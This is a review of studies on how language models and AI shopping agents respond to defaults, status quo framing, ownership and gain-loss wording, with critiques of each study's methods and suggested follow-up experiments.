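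With a product preselected, agents bought it in about 92% of choices without reasoning and 86% with high reasoning, so the default added roughly 42 and 36 percentage points. The default rotated between the two products in each pair, so the 92% is an average over both. Since neither product can exceed 100%, agents must have bought even the less popular one at least 84% of the time when it was preselected. They therefore cannot have kept the default only when they already liked it.

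The average also hides large differences between models. With high reasoning, Gemini 3.5 Flash kept the default in 48% of choices, down from 84%, and the default no longer had a detectable effect on it. That fall alone would lower a simple average of six models by 6 points, as much as the whole drop from 92% to 86%. This one model may therefore account for most of the average benefit of reasoning. Claude Haiku 4.5, by contrast, kept the default every time. Defaults affected the smaller models as a group more than the larger ones, though this comparison was exploratory and had not been planned in advance.

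In a third condition, nothing was preselected, but one product in each category was labelled as having the highest customer satisfaction. Agents chose the labelled product 96% of the time without reasoning and 98% with it. Halimeh and colleagues conclude that reasoning changes what influences an agent instead of making it less easily influenced. It seems at least as plausible that reasoning helped the agents weigh the evidence better. A satisfaction rating is a reason to buy one carton of milk over another, especially for an agent that knows nothing about the user's tastes, while a ticked box is at best a hint. An agent that reasoned well would therefore give the tick less weight and the rating more, as these agents did. However, the rise from 96% to 98% is too small to support much of a conclusion about reasoning.

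The shop copied one that Ingendahl and colleagues used in a 2021 experiment with people. The default and the label also influenced people's choices, but Halimeh and colleagues report that the agents responded more strongly. Human shoppers who enjoy effortful thinking were less likely to follow the default, but this pattern was weak and inconsistent. Reasoning had a clearer effect on the agents. These two findings are only loosely comparable, because the researchers switched reasoning on experimentally in the models, while people who enjoy thinking differ from other people in many ways.

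The agents' instructions were to "select your preferred product in each category" and did not mention that the preselection was random. Some agents may have kept the preselected products because they assumed these were the user's usual purchases.

### Agents that choose without writing

Some developers now sell "decision models", which read text and return a probability for each option in a list, but don't write text. In *Nudging Decision Models*, Kaltenpoth, Bösch and colleagues (2026) tested three of these models in the same grocery shop, with 600 runs each. The models bought the preselected product in 97.5% to 99.9% of choices, compared with 47% to 49% at baseline. The satisfaction label was less effective, at 75% to 96%.

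The researchers see this as the machine counterpart of fast, automatic thinking in people. The results fit that description, but the way the agents chose actions may have exaggerated the default's effect. At each step, the software carried out whichever action the model considered most probable. A slight preference can therefore produce near-total compliance: if a model gave the preselected milk a probability of 51% and its rival 49%, the agent would buy the preselected milk every time.

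Keeping the default also took fewer steps. An agent that went straight to the next category would leave the preselected product in its basket without having chosen it. The same could have happened in the earlier grocery experiment. To measure how strongly a default affects a model's choice, it helps to look at the probability the model gives each option, and to use a task in which keeping the default saves no work.

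### Measuring net pull

Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026), in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, did both. They asked seven models to pick a number from 0 to 30 and recorded the probabilities that each model gave to possible answers. Their measure is a default's net pull, which for a default d is

net pull = P(d when d is the default) − P(d at baseline).

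Suppose a model picks 18 with probability 0.10 when the question mentions no default, and 0.85 when 18 is the default. The net pull is the difference, 0.75. A value of 0 means that the default made no difference, and a negative value means that it made the model less likely to pick that number. The net pull can be at most 1 minus the probability without a default, so a default can't raise the probability much if the model nearly always picks that number without one.

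The numbers were moves in two games. In the extraction game, four players each take between 0 and 30 tokens from a shared resource. The group's total earnings grow until the players have taken 46 tokens, then shrink, and turn negative above 92. The group does best if everyone takes 11 or 12. A selfish player would take about 18 if the others did the same. In the contribution game, four players start with 50 units each and put between 0 and 30 into a common account. If the contributions total at least 60, everyone keeps the rest of their money. Otherwise, everyone loses 90% of it. An equal share of the 60 is 15 units per player.

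At baseline, the question ended after the rules. In the other conditions, it continued with a line such as "Your extraction this round: 18." and one of four sentences about that number. The model had to type a number either way, so keeping the default saved no effort. The table shows the average net pull of each sentence across models and default values. The last two columns show how much probability two of the models assigned to the default in the extraction game.

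| Sentence (with 18 as the default) | Extraction game, mean net pull | Contribution game, mean net pull | Llama 3.3, default 18 | GPT-5.1, default 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "This value is pre-selected for you; you can change it if you want." | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| "The value 18 has been pre-filled; you may keep it or choose another." | 0.70 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| "A value of 18 is shown by default; select whatever number you prefer." | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
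| "The system suggests 18; choose your preferred number." | 0.70 | 0.32 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, never accepted this default when the third sentence was used, but almost always accepted it with any of the others. An evaluator who tested only one sentence could therefore conclude either that Llama always accepts this default or that it never does. GPT-5.1's choices hardly changed with the wording when the default was 26, a number that makes little sense for either a cooperative or a selfish player to choose.

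Llama accepted a default that made sense in the game, and the wording mattered only for that default. When the default was 26, which didn't make sense, Llama gave it a probability of 0.01 or less under all four sentences, so it was not simply copying the last number it had read.

### Permission or something else?

The table doesn't support well Montero-Porras and colleagues' explanation that permission weakens a default and instruction strengthens it. All four sentences leave the choice open, and none instructs the model to keep the number. The sentence that probably gives the most explicit permission, "you may keep it or choose another", had the strongest pull in both games. "The system suggests 18", which the researchers call instructive, had more pull than the neutral sentence in the extraction game but less in the contribution game.

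The only consistent result was that the third sentence had the weakest pull. It differs from the others in several ways, any of which could be responsible. It describes the number only as "shown", names no one who might have recommended it, doesn't mention keeping it, and tells the model to select whatever it prefers. The request for a preference can't be enough by itself, since the fourth sentence also contains one and had a strong pull in the extraction game. Repeating the number doesn't explain the others' stronger pull, because the third sentence repeats it too.

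A follow-up could separate these possibilities by splitting each sentence at the semicolon and pairing every first half with every second half. If "select whatever number you prefer" weakened the default after all four openings, the invitation to choose would be the cause. If "is shown by default" weakened the default whatever came next, the description of the number would matter more.

The paper also claims that wording matters more than "the identity of the model". Some individual cases, such as Llama's, fit this claim, but the averages suggest the opposite. Mean net pull for the four sentences ranged from 0.42 to 0.70 in the extraction game and from 0.15 to 0.43 in the contribution game. The models' averages over the four sentences varied more, from 0.32 to 0.77 and from 0 to about 0.63. The default had no net pull on Google's open model Gemma 4 under any wording in the contribution game,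 although its average pull on Gemma 4 was among the strongest in the extraction game. We need to know the model, the task and the wording to predict a default's effect.

The researchers also asked whether a default has more effect when it differs from the model's favourite number. With the neutral sentence, such defaults had an average net pull of 0.58 in the extraction game, compared with 0.25 for defaults that matched the favourite. This comparison is hard to trust because the "favourite" was only the most likely of the numbers that the study used as defaults. For example, GPT-5.4's favourite was 30, which had a net pull of 0.95 as the default. Its baseline probability was therefore at most 0.05, so the model would usually have picked another number.

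The defaults' net pull fell in both games when the models could answer only 0, 15 or 30 instead of choosing among 31 numbers. Many real menus are short, so the figures from the 31-number version may overstate how much a default would affect choices in a form with three options.

The models were not consistently more suggestible than people. In an earlier experiment with the extraction game, people took an average of 14.4 tokens without a default, 12.9 when the default was 11 and 19.8 when it was 23. They moved 44% of the way to the lower default and 63% of the way to the higher one. On average, the models moved 110% of the way to the lower default, slightly overshooting it, and 59% of the way to the higher one. These figures cover only first decisions. The effect on people faded over later rounds, while each model made a single choice.

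The researchers switched reasoning off and told the models to answer without explanation, because text written before the answer would have changed the probabilities they wanted to measure. But in the other two studies, more reasoning often weakened the effect of defaults, so these results may not carry over to an agent that reasons before answering. The method also requires access to a model's probabilities, which excluded Claude and Gemini.

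### Best-seller labels and the first product viewed

Many cues in online shops resemble a default but don't preselect anything. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, tested some of these with ABxLab, software that alters web pages before an agent sees them. Agents running on 17 models looked at two products in separate browser tabs and had to put the better one in the cart. The researchers varied which product came first and added labels such as "This product is a best seller!" They also gave 30 people the same kind of choice.

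Viewing order had a large effect on a few models. GPT-4.1 Nano was 89 percentage points more likely to choose a product when it came first, while Claude 3.5 Haiku was 35 points less likely. For people, the difference was 4 points, which could be due to chance. The models' results could be a plain order effect rather than a sign that they use the first product as a reference point. When both products had the same rating and price, most models favoured the second one, so they were not simply sticking with the first product they saw.

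Labels raised people's probability of choosing a product by about 10 percentage points on average, compared with 31 for GPT-4o and 13 for GPT-5. When ratings and prices were equal, the effects on the two models rose to 62 and 53 points. The largest effect came from a label naming the product as a top pick of Wirecutter, a well-known review site. As with the satisfaction labels, an agent that follows such a recommendation may be using it as evidence of quality. GPT-5's increase from 13 to 53 points is still informative about defaults, because the label had more influence when the options were closer in value, as loss aversion and the simple bonus both predict. The comparison is only approximate because the two sets of products were different.

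In a further test with six models, the researchers added a sentence about the user. The labels had almost no effect when this sentence stated that the user didn't trust expert recommendations. When it stated that the user valued them highly, agents followed the labels nearly every time and paid little attention to price or rating. An agent's response to a cue can therefore depend on what it has read about the user, and the main experiments on defaults didn't include such information.

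### From groceries to a pension plan

Most of the shopping evidence comes from choices in which little was at stake. The two pastas in the grocery shop were similar, so the wrong choice would have done little harm. Cherep and colleagues deliberately paired products from the same category with similar ratings and prices. Agents also had to pick one of the two, and could not ask the user a question, keep looking or leave without buying.

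Defaults could matter less or more when an agent chooses a pension plan or health insurance than they do for groceries or number games. The options may differ by thousands of dollars, and a good agent would know the user's age, income and medical needs. If it compared the plans on those facts, which one was preselected might have little influence. But such plans are also harder to compare than groceries, and an agent that can't work out which is best may fall back on the one already selected. The experiments on groceries and number games don't show which would happen.

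They also don't measure how much an agent would sacrifice to keep a default. If the agent saw almost no difference between two products, a tiny bonus for the preselected one would be enough to produce a rate of 92%. An experimenter could measure the bonus directly by making the default worse in small steps. Suppose an agent is choosing between two phone plans that are identical except for price, and the more expensive one is preselected. The experimenter starts with a difference of $1 a month and raises it until the agent switches. If the agent switches at $1, the default costs the user almost nothing. If it doesn't switch until the difference reaches $20, the default could cost a user almost $240 a year.

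## Do models favour the current state of affairs or what they are said to own?

A prompt can supply a reference point without preselecting an option, for example by mentioning that a company already uses one of two suppliers, or that the model has just received a mug. Nothing takes effect if the model doesn't answer. Results from these tests are much less consistent than those from tests of defaults. Some models favour the current state of affairs more than people do, while others favour change. People tend to put a higher price on an item when they own it, but several small models put a lower price on it.

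### Old questions and new ones about the status quo

The economist John Horton ran one of the first tests in 2023, in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*. He gave GPT-3 the budget question from 1988, in which a safety commission divides its money between cars and highways, and asked it to answer as people with different opinions on road safety. GPT-3 chose a split more often when the prompt presented it as the current one. The result is mostly of historical interest, because GPT-3 is far weaker than today's models and its training data may have included descriptions of the original experiment.

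Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, avoided the second problem by generating new questions. They tested 20 models for 30 biases, using 200 invented situations in which a manager makes a decision. In the status quo test, the prompt presents one of the manager's two options as the status quo and the other as an alternative. A second version swaps these descriptions. A model that simply prefers the first option should prefer it equally in both versions, so any difference has to come from the description. The models could reason freely before giving a rating on a seven-point scale.

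On average, the models strongly favoured whichever option was not the status quo. GPT-4o scored −0.43 on a scale from −1 to 1, where positive scores indicate status quo bias. The only other bias of the 30 that was strongly reversed was the disposition effect, the tendency of investors to sell shares that have risen and keep those that have fallen.

The score is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size. It is usually the difference between the two ratings divided by the larger one, so a move from 1 to 2 on the rating scale counts as 0.5, while a move from 6 to 7 counts as 0.14. We can't convert −0.43 into a number of changed decisions. But a program that answered at random scored about zero, so the method does not seem to create a preference for change by itself.

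The scenarios themselves might lead models to prefer change. A manager who is considering an alternative usually has a reason, so a model could infer that something is wrong with the present arrangement. Human managers might make the same inference, but the evaluation had no human participants. The scenarios could be changed to say that the company reviews all its arrangements every year and that nobody has complained about this one. If the preference for change then disappeared, the models had probably been making a sensible inference from the original scenarios.

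*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reused these questions on GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. Across all 30 biases, the bias-inducing versions moved the models' answers by an average of −4.3, −7.7 and −2.7 percentage points respectively. These averages are very weak evidence about status quo bias, which accounts for only one-thirtieth of the questions. They also combine tests in which a bias should raise the answer with tests in which it should lower it, so large effects can cancel out. In addition, both versions of the status quo question contain a status quo, although *CogBias* describes the first version of each question as free of any bias trigger.

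### Selling prices and buying prices

Experimenters measure the endowment effect by asking for the least that an owner would accept for an item (the selling price) and the most that a non-owner would pay for it (the buying price). In people, the gap between the two is usually positive:

gap = average selling price − average buying price.

*Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?* (2023) describes an early test of ChatGPT that did not use prices. Researchers told ChatGPT to take the perspective of a coin collector who had found an extremely rare coin two years earlier and had now found the only other one in existence. ChatGPT valued the coin it had owned for longer more highly than the new one, and so did human participants. But collectors are known to be sentimental about their coins, so the answer may have portrayed a collector well without showing how ChatGPT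 would value something itself.

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, asked models to price cheap everyday goods, including a plain white mug, a notebook, a USB drive and a travel umbrella. In the selling prompt, they described the item, added "You have just been given this brand new item" and asked for the minimum price the model would accept. In the buying prompt, they gave the same description but stated that the model did not own the item, and asked for the maximum it would pay.

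Every model tested named lower prices as a seller than as a buyer. Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, would sell for $5.17 and buy for $7.89 on average, a gap of −$2.72. Someone could make money by buying each item from the model and selling it back.

Tak and colleagues first suspected that the model took selling to mean clearing out unwanted things, so they tested two more selling prompts. In one, the model had bought the item but now wanted to get rid of it, and the average selling price was $3.84. In the other, the item was an unexpected gift that somebody else had asked to buy, and the average was $4.13. The higher price for the gift is consistent with their suspicion, but both prices were still well below the buying price.

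Both were also below the original selling price of $5.17. If the model had been treating the original sale as a clear-out, an eager buyer should have raised the price. It fell by about a dollar, so the clear-out explanation looks weak. The gap also remained when the researchers steered the model toward sadness or disgust, either through instructions or by altering its internal activity. In people, sadness often reverses the usual gap by lowering selling prices and raising buying prices.

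Tak and colleagues suggest that training to be helpful leads models to name a fair price instead of one that serves their interests. This could explain why there is no endowment effect, but it doesn't explain the reversal. If the model thought $6 was a fair price for a mug, it should name $6 as both buyer and seller. To produce a negative gap, the model would have to be generous to the other side in both roles, which goes beyond fairness.

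The words "minimum" and "maximum" could explain this more simply. A model that estimates that items like these sell for between $5 and $8 might take "minimum" to mean the bottom of that range and "maximum" to mean the top. It would then sell for $5 and buy for $8, which is close to what Qwen3-4B did on average. People see these words too and still ask for more as sellers than they offer as buyers, but the sellers are holding a real mug and the buyers are spending their own money.

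An experimenter could test this by naming the price and asking for a choice. One prompt would tell the model it owns a mug and offer $6 for it. Another would let the model choose between a mug and $6, as in the "chooser" groups in human studies. If ownership matters, the model should end up with the mug more often in the first case. Neither prompt mentions a minimum or maximum price, so the reversed gap should disappear if those words caused it.

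It is also unclear whether these models treat anything as their own. In one of Tak and colleagues' examples, Qwen3-4B had to choose between receiving $20 and $30. In its written reasoning, it went back and forth on whether an AI can prefer or receive money and concluded that it should answer "Indifferent", but its final answer was the $30. When a model reasons like this before naming a price for a mug, the price may depend more on its guess about the purpose of the question than on any attachment to the mug.

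### Do the prompts or the models explain the difference?

Malberg and colleagues also asked models for a selling price and a buying price, but got a different result. GPT-4o scored 0.06, a tiny gap in the same direction as in humans. By average score, the endowment effect ranked near the bottom of the 30 biases, although it wasn't one of the two that were strongly reversed.

The two studies differ in several ways that could affect their results. Malberg and colleagues used an asset in a business setting and had models choose from 11 percentages between 0% and 100%. Tak and colleagues used household goods and let models name any price in dollars. If models take 100% to be the market price, the percentage scale could hide an endowment effect, because a seller can't ask for more than that. Most models in Malberg and colleagues' 2024 evaluation answered without a separate reasoning mode, while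 Tak and colleagues concentrated on small reasoning models.

The prompts probably explain at least part of the difference. Changing the story behind the sale moved Qwen3-4B's selling price by more than a dollar, and switching from dollars to percentages is a much bigger change. But none of the rewordings brought the selling price up to the buying price, so some of the difference may come from the models. Both studies included versions of Llama 3.1, so giving Llama both sets of prompts would show how much the prompts matter. Giving the dollar prompts to GPT-4o would show whether the reversal is limited to small models.

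Neither study found a strong endowment effect like the one seen in people. Qwen3-4B also showed little sign of loss aversion when it could accept or reject coin-flip bets. This is consistent with the missing endowment effect, which in people is usually explained by loss aversion. However, a model without loss aversion should give equal buying and selling prices, so the reversal needs another explanation.

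### Doing nothing and saying "no"

Status quo bias is easy to confuse with omission bias because keeping the status quo often means doing nothing. People with omission bias prefer harm from doing nothing to equal or smaller harm from acting. For example, a parent might refuse a vaccine with a small risk of serious side effects even though the disease is more dangerous.

In *Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared several models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. When a dilemma set the greater good against a moral rule, the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. A second study with 474 people found the same thing. It also found that most of the models, unlike people, leaned toward answering "no", so their advice could flip when the researchers reworded the question.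 Both biases appeared in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts too.

A preference for inaction and a lean toward "no" both produce the answer "no" to the question "Should I do this?", and so does status quo bias if acting would change things. Rewording can separate all three. Suppose a model runs a clinic that currently treats its patients with drug A, drug B is about as good, and the model has to decide whether to sign a form. The scenario can vary in what happens if nobody signs, and the question can ask about either signing the form or leaving it unsigned. The table shows the answer each tendency would produce on its own.

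| What happens without a signature | Question | Preference for inaction | Lean toward "no" | Status quo bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The clinic stays on drug A | Do you sign? | No | No | No |
| The clinic stays on drug A | Do you leave it unsigned? | Yes | No | Yes |
| The clinic moves to drug B | Do you sign? | No | No | Yes |
| The clinic moves to drug B | Do you leave it unsigned? | Yes | No | No |

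Each of the three tendencies produces a different pattern of answers across the four questions, though no single question separates all three. In the last two rows, the contract for drug A is about to expire, so the clinic changes drugs unless somebody acts. This resembles the example in which the green electricity tariff is ticked on the form while the household is still on the standard one. The option that takes effect without a signature is still the default, so a preference for inaction and a default effect are hard to tell apart. An experimenter could remove both by requiring a signature either way, on a form for drug A or a form for drug B. A model that still favours drug A because the clinic already uses it has status quo bias. Huang and colleagues cite 1992 experiments by Ritov and Baron that separated these tendencies in people.

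Models may have more than one of these tendencies at once. Suppose a model leaves the form unsigned in 90% of runs when asked "Do you sign?", but in only 60% when asked "Do you leave it unsigned?" The tendency to answer "no" favours inaction in the first wording and action in the second. If it is equally strong in both, it shifts the rate of inaction by 15 percentage points in each direction, and the model would leave the form unsigned 75% of the time without it. An experiment that used only the first wording would overstate the preference for inaction.

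Cheung and colleagues' results may be compatible with the preference for change that Malberg and colleagues found, although the two seem to conflict. In the management questions, the model rated two options for a company, and changing course didn't obviously hurt anyone. In the moral dilemmas, acting could make the model responsible for harm. A model could prefer a new supplier and still refuse to recommend an action that injures one person to save several. The two studies used different questions and partly different models, so this explanation needs a direct test, for instance by asking the four clinic questions in a harmless version and a harmful one.

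### Predicting what people will choose

Some researchers want models to predict what people would choose in a situation, rather than make the choice themselves. If a model correctly predicts that people will stick with the status quo, that doesn't show that the model itself has status quo bias.

Pilli and Nallur tested predictions of this kind against the choices of the 1,648 people in their chatbot experiment. Before the decision, each person either answered a few easy questions or did a demanding exercise in arithmetic and memory. People showed status quo bias in the budget question and in a choice between two college jobs, but not in the investment question. The demanding exercise did not affect this bias.

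The researchers then gave models each participant's age, sex, employment and other details, plus the conversation up to the decision, and had the models answer in the participant's place. One prompt told the model only that it was a participant in a research study. Another told it to act as a human highly susceptible to cognitive biases, including status quo bias. The table compares people with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Effect sizes are given as Cohen's h, which measures the difference between two percentages. A value of 0.5 is roughly a shift from 38% to 62%, and 2.77 is roughly a shift from 1% to 99%. Each cell lists the number for the easy conversation first, then the number for the demanding one.

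| Question | People | GPT-4.1, told it is a participant | GPT-4.1, told to be biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | 0.78 / 0.79 | 1.50 / 0.89 | 2.78 / 2.78 |
| Investment | 0.08 / 0.04 | 0.15 / 0.01 | 2.77 / 2.76 |
| College jobs | 0.46 / 0.58 | 2.78 / 2.77 | 2.19 / 2.63 |

With the plain prompt, GPT-4.1 correctly predicted which questions would produce status quo bias, but it greatly exaggerated the effect in the jobs question. When prompted to be biased, it also predicted a very large effect in the investment question, where people had shown none.

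The model's settings may account for much of the exaggeration. The researchers had GPT-4.1 give its most probable answer every time, so a slight preference could become near-certainty, as with the decision models in the grocery shop. Choosing the most probable answer is the best way to predict what one person will do, but it exaggerates differences across a population. A fairer test of whether the model can estimate the strength of the bias would be to ask it what percentage of people would stay in their current job, or to record the probability it gives each answer.

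GPT-4.1 was only moderately good at predicting individuals' choices. It predicted 72% correctly in the budget question and 76% in the investment question, but only 53% in the jobs question, where random guessing would get 50%. It also seems to have learned little from what each person had said, since its accuracy hardly changed when the researchers replaced participants' replies with random text.

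Pilli and Nallur checked whether each model showed a bias where people did and no bias where they didn't, across six problems and both types of conversation. Half of these 12 comparisons concerned framing. With the plain prompt, GPT-4.1 matched people in 9 of the 12 and the newer GPT-5 in 4, so a more capable model is not automatically a better stand-in for people.

A model's own answer can be far from its prediction of what people will choose, as the investment question shows. When GPT-4.1 received only the question, with no mention of a study or a participant, its answers matched people's choices 28% of the time. Adding the participant's details and the instruction to take part in a study raised this to 62%, and adding the earlier conversation raised it to 76%. On the budget question, its answers matched people's choices 72% of the time in all three conditions.

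The role in the prompt can therefore change the answer even when the decision problem stays the same. This makes the earlier results harder to interpret. Horton's GPT-3 answered on behalf of people with assigned opinions and ChatGPT answered as a coin collector, so both may have been predicting human behaviour. Malberg and colleagues' models also had a role, as managers, but nobody told them to imitate a typical manager's decisions. To find out what an assistant favours when it gives advice, an experimenter would need to ask as a user would: "We currently use supplier A. Should we stay with them or move to supplier B?"

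## Does wording an outcome as a gain or a loss change the choice?

An experimenter can move the reference point without changing what anyone owns by describing the same amounts of money as gains in one question and losses in another. Many models choose differently in the two questions, and some shift more than people do. Reasoning models look steadier, but the best evidence for this comes from questions where one option has the higher expected payoff (each amount multiplied by its probability, then added up), so a model can choose by calculating.

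### One gamble in two wordings

Kahneman and Tversky published the standard pair of questions in 1979. In the gain version, you have received $1,000 and choose between a sure $500 more and a coin flip for either $1,000 more or nothing more. In the loss version, you have received $2,000 and choose between a sure loss of $500 and a coin flip between losing $1,000 and losing nothing. In both versions, the sure option leaves you with $1,500 and the coin flip leaves you with $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the sure option in the gain version and the coin flip in the loss version.

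Prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of risky choice, explains the reversal if people take the money they have just received as their reference point. It also assumes that each further dollar gained or lost matters less than the one before (diminishing sensitivity).

Suppose the value of a gain is its square root. A sure $500 is then worth 22.4, and an even chance of $1,000 is worth half of 31.6, or 15.8, so the sure option is better. If the amounts are losses, the values become negative, and the coin flip is better because −15.8 is higher than −22.4. A model can therefore show this reversal without loss aversion. Counting losses 2.25 times as much changes the values to −50.3 for the sure loss and −35.6 for the coin flip, so the coin flip is still better.

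Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, gave this pair of questions to several models 100 times each. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro reversed their choice every time, as people tend to, while Llama 3 70B took the sure option in both versions every time. The questions kept the original amounts, so the problem and its usual answers may have been in the models' training data.

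Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, relied less on a single wording by testing four risk scenarios, each in its original form, two paraphrases and a mirrored version with the opposite wording. Six models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick, made 11,519 choices. All six chose the safe option less often when the question described outcomes as losses rather than gains, by 27 to 79 percentage points.

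The gap shrank when the models first read two cards with more information about the options. However, most of that information counted against the risky option, and the format of the prompt also changed. Among 198 students who saw the same scenarios, the gap was 19 points for decisions they made after opening at most one card. Even the least affected model shifted more than the students did, but the comparison is rough because the students answered the gain scenarios before the loss scenarios.

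AI models that answer in place of people may exaggerate how much risk people take when facing losses. Iwamoto, Ishihara and Ida, in *Comparing Risk Preferences and Loss Aversion in Humans and AI*, surveyed 4,838 people and had an AI model answer as personas built from demographic details. The AI's answers were similar to people's for gains, but it took more risks than people did when the outcomes were losses.

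### Reasoning models and conversational models

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, compared 20 models with 360 Americans on the same gambles. Seven of the models were widely used systems such as GPT-5.1, seven were open models, and six were intermediate training stages of one open family, Olmo 3. The study used three pairs of gambles:

| Option A | Option B | Expected payoff of A | Expected payoff of B |
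|---|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of $100 | 34% chance of $96 | $33.00 | $32.64 |
| 80% chance of $5,000 | $3,500 for certain | $4,000 | $3,500 |
| 10% chance of $7 | 20% chance of $4 | $0.70 | $0.80 |

In the loss versions, the same amounts became losses. The researchers also swapped the order of the options and asked for no explanation, a one-sentence explanation or a brief mathematical one. Some questions stated the probabilities, while others listed 20 or 100 past payoffs. Each model answered 324 different questions, ten times each.

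The models fell into two groups. The reasoning models GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose much like a calculator that always picks the option with the higher expected payoff. The correlation between their choices and the calculator's was between 0.86 and 1, compared with below 0.5 for four conversational models (GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek Chat and Claude Haiku 4.5) and 0.14 for people. The order of the options made almost no difference to the reasoning models but strongly affected the conversational ones. Neither group chose much like people. Claude Haiku 4.5 came closest, with a correlation of 0.42 between its choices and people's.

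When the questions listed past payoffs instead of probabilities, the choices of all seven widely used models moved away from the calculator's and toward people's. The change was small for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 but large for the conversational models. Most of the open reasoning models also changed a great deal, so reasoning did not guarantee the same choice in both formats.

Ge and colleagues also report that gain or loss wording had little effect on the reasoning models and a large effect on the conversational ones, with people closer to the reasoning models. But the comparison changes more than the wording, because losing $3,500 is a different outcome from winning $3,500. Someone who follows expected payoffs would choose a gamble that wins $4,000 on average over a certain gain of $3,500, but would choose a certain loss of $3,500 over a gamble that loses $4,000 on average. Switching between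 the two versions therefore earns a perfect score on the study's measure of consistency.

Prospect theory also predicts a switch here, but in the opposite direction, with people choosing the certain $3,500 when it is a gain and the gamble when it is a loss. Someone who chose this way would also get the full score, while someone who took the certain amount both times would get zero. The measure also makes it easier for people to score well, because it uses the choices of the whole group. If the group splits evenly on a loss question, its score for that pair of questions is at least one half, however it answered the gain question.

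The study therefore shows that the reasoning models follow expected payoffs whether the amounts are gains or losses. It doesn't show what they would do with the 1979 pair, where both options have the same expected payoff.

### Does training in mathematics make the difference?

For several open models, Ge and colleagues could compare a conversational version with a related version trained for mathematics or reasoning. The formula they fitted to the choices includes a number for decisiveness, which measures how reliably a model takes the option that scores higher under the formula. A value near 0 means that the model chooses almost at random, and they capped the value at 1,000.

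| Conversational version → version trained to reason | Decisiveness for gains | Decisiveness for losses |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct → Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 57 → 1,000 | 0.01 → 403 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct → Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 56 → 726 | 0.01 → 1,000 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct → Olmo-3-7B-Think | 215 → 1,000 | 121 → 1,000 |

The two conversational Qwen models chose almost at random when the amounts were losses, but related models did not. Ge and colleagues conclude that training in mathematical reasoning is the main difference between the two groups. The comparison between the Qwen2.5 models supports this well, since one of them is a mathematics model.

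The Olmo models complicate the explanation. The conversational version started from a checkpoint of the reasoning version, saved after the first stage of fine-tuning in reasoning. The checkpoint's choices already fitted the formula almost perfectly, but the model became less consistent after further training as a chat model. Training in mathematics may not be enough if the model later learns to answer without working through the problem.

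In *Prospect Theory Fails for LLMs*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) told ordinary, non-reasoning models to answer without reasoning because, they say, nearly all models otherwise calculate each option's expected value and choose the higher one. If so, this too suggests that much of the contrast may come from whether a model works out the answer before committing to one. Ge and colleagues' request for a letter and a mathematical explanation was not a good test of this, because a model could pick the letter first and justify it afterwards.

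### Does prospect theory describe the models' choices?

Two papers from August 2025 reach apparently opposite conclusions about prospect theory, but they tested different parts of it. Payne (2025), in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, reports that the theory often predicts what models choose, while Wang and colleagues state in their title that it fails.

Payne wrote new scenarios about business, careers, sport and international crises, and gave them to five models, including OpenAI's reasoning model o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 with and without its reasoning mode. Each scenario offered a guaranteed half point, a 50% chance of one point or a 25% chance of two, so all three options had the same expected payoff. Payne scored the choices from 0 (safest) to 2 (riskiest), and subtracted the average score in the gain version from the average in the loss version. Prospect theory predicts a positive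 difference.

The results depended heavily on the story. In a championship game, the difference was between +1.40 and +1.84 for every model, out of a maximum of 2. In a border dispute, it was between +0.24 and +0.64. It was close to zero in a business merger and negative for all five models in a career change. The models chose the guaranteed job 87% of the time when the career story was about decline, and 42% of the time when it was about opportunity.

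The championship result is weaker evidence for an effect of wording than it appears, because the two versions describe different games. In the gain version, the score is tied with two minutes left, and the safe tactic guarantees a half-point lead. In the loss version, the team is 15 points behind, and the safe tactic only stops the deficit from growing by half a point. A coach who wants to win has good reason to play safe when tied and take risks when far behind. GPT-4o gave essentially this reason for its choice.

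The border dispute is a closer comparison, since the options are almost the same in both versions. The models chose to negotiate, the safe option, in 25% of runs when their own land was under threat and in 68% when the crisis was a chance to gain territory. Even here, the difference might arise because defending one's own land seems to justify more risk than taking someone else's.

Reasoning made no consistent difference. In the championship game, Claude Sonnet 4 scored +1.68 with its reasoning mode and +1.80 without it, and o3 scored +1.64. In the military scenarios, o3 correctly calculated the expected payoffs about 85% of the time, but it still took more risks in the loss versions. This is compatible with the steadiness Ge and colleagues found, because a model can choose by calculation if one gamble has a higher expected payoff. If the payoffs are equal, it has to decide on other grounds,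 including details of the story.

Payne also gave GPT-4o and o3 versions written in mathematical notation, without a story. The models rated the options equally good in 396 of 400 runs. When they had to pick one, they always chose the certain option, in both the gain and the loss versions. Payne concludes that the framing effect comes from the language of the scenarios. That may be right, but o3's explanations refer to a value function in which twice the gain counts twice as much. If the problem supplied that function, it ruled out diminishing sensitivity, and the result provides little evidence about the effect of the wording.

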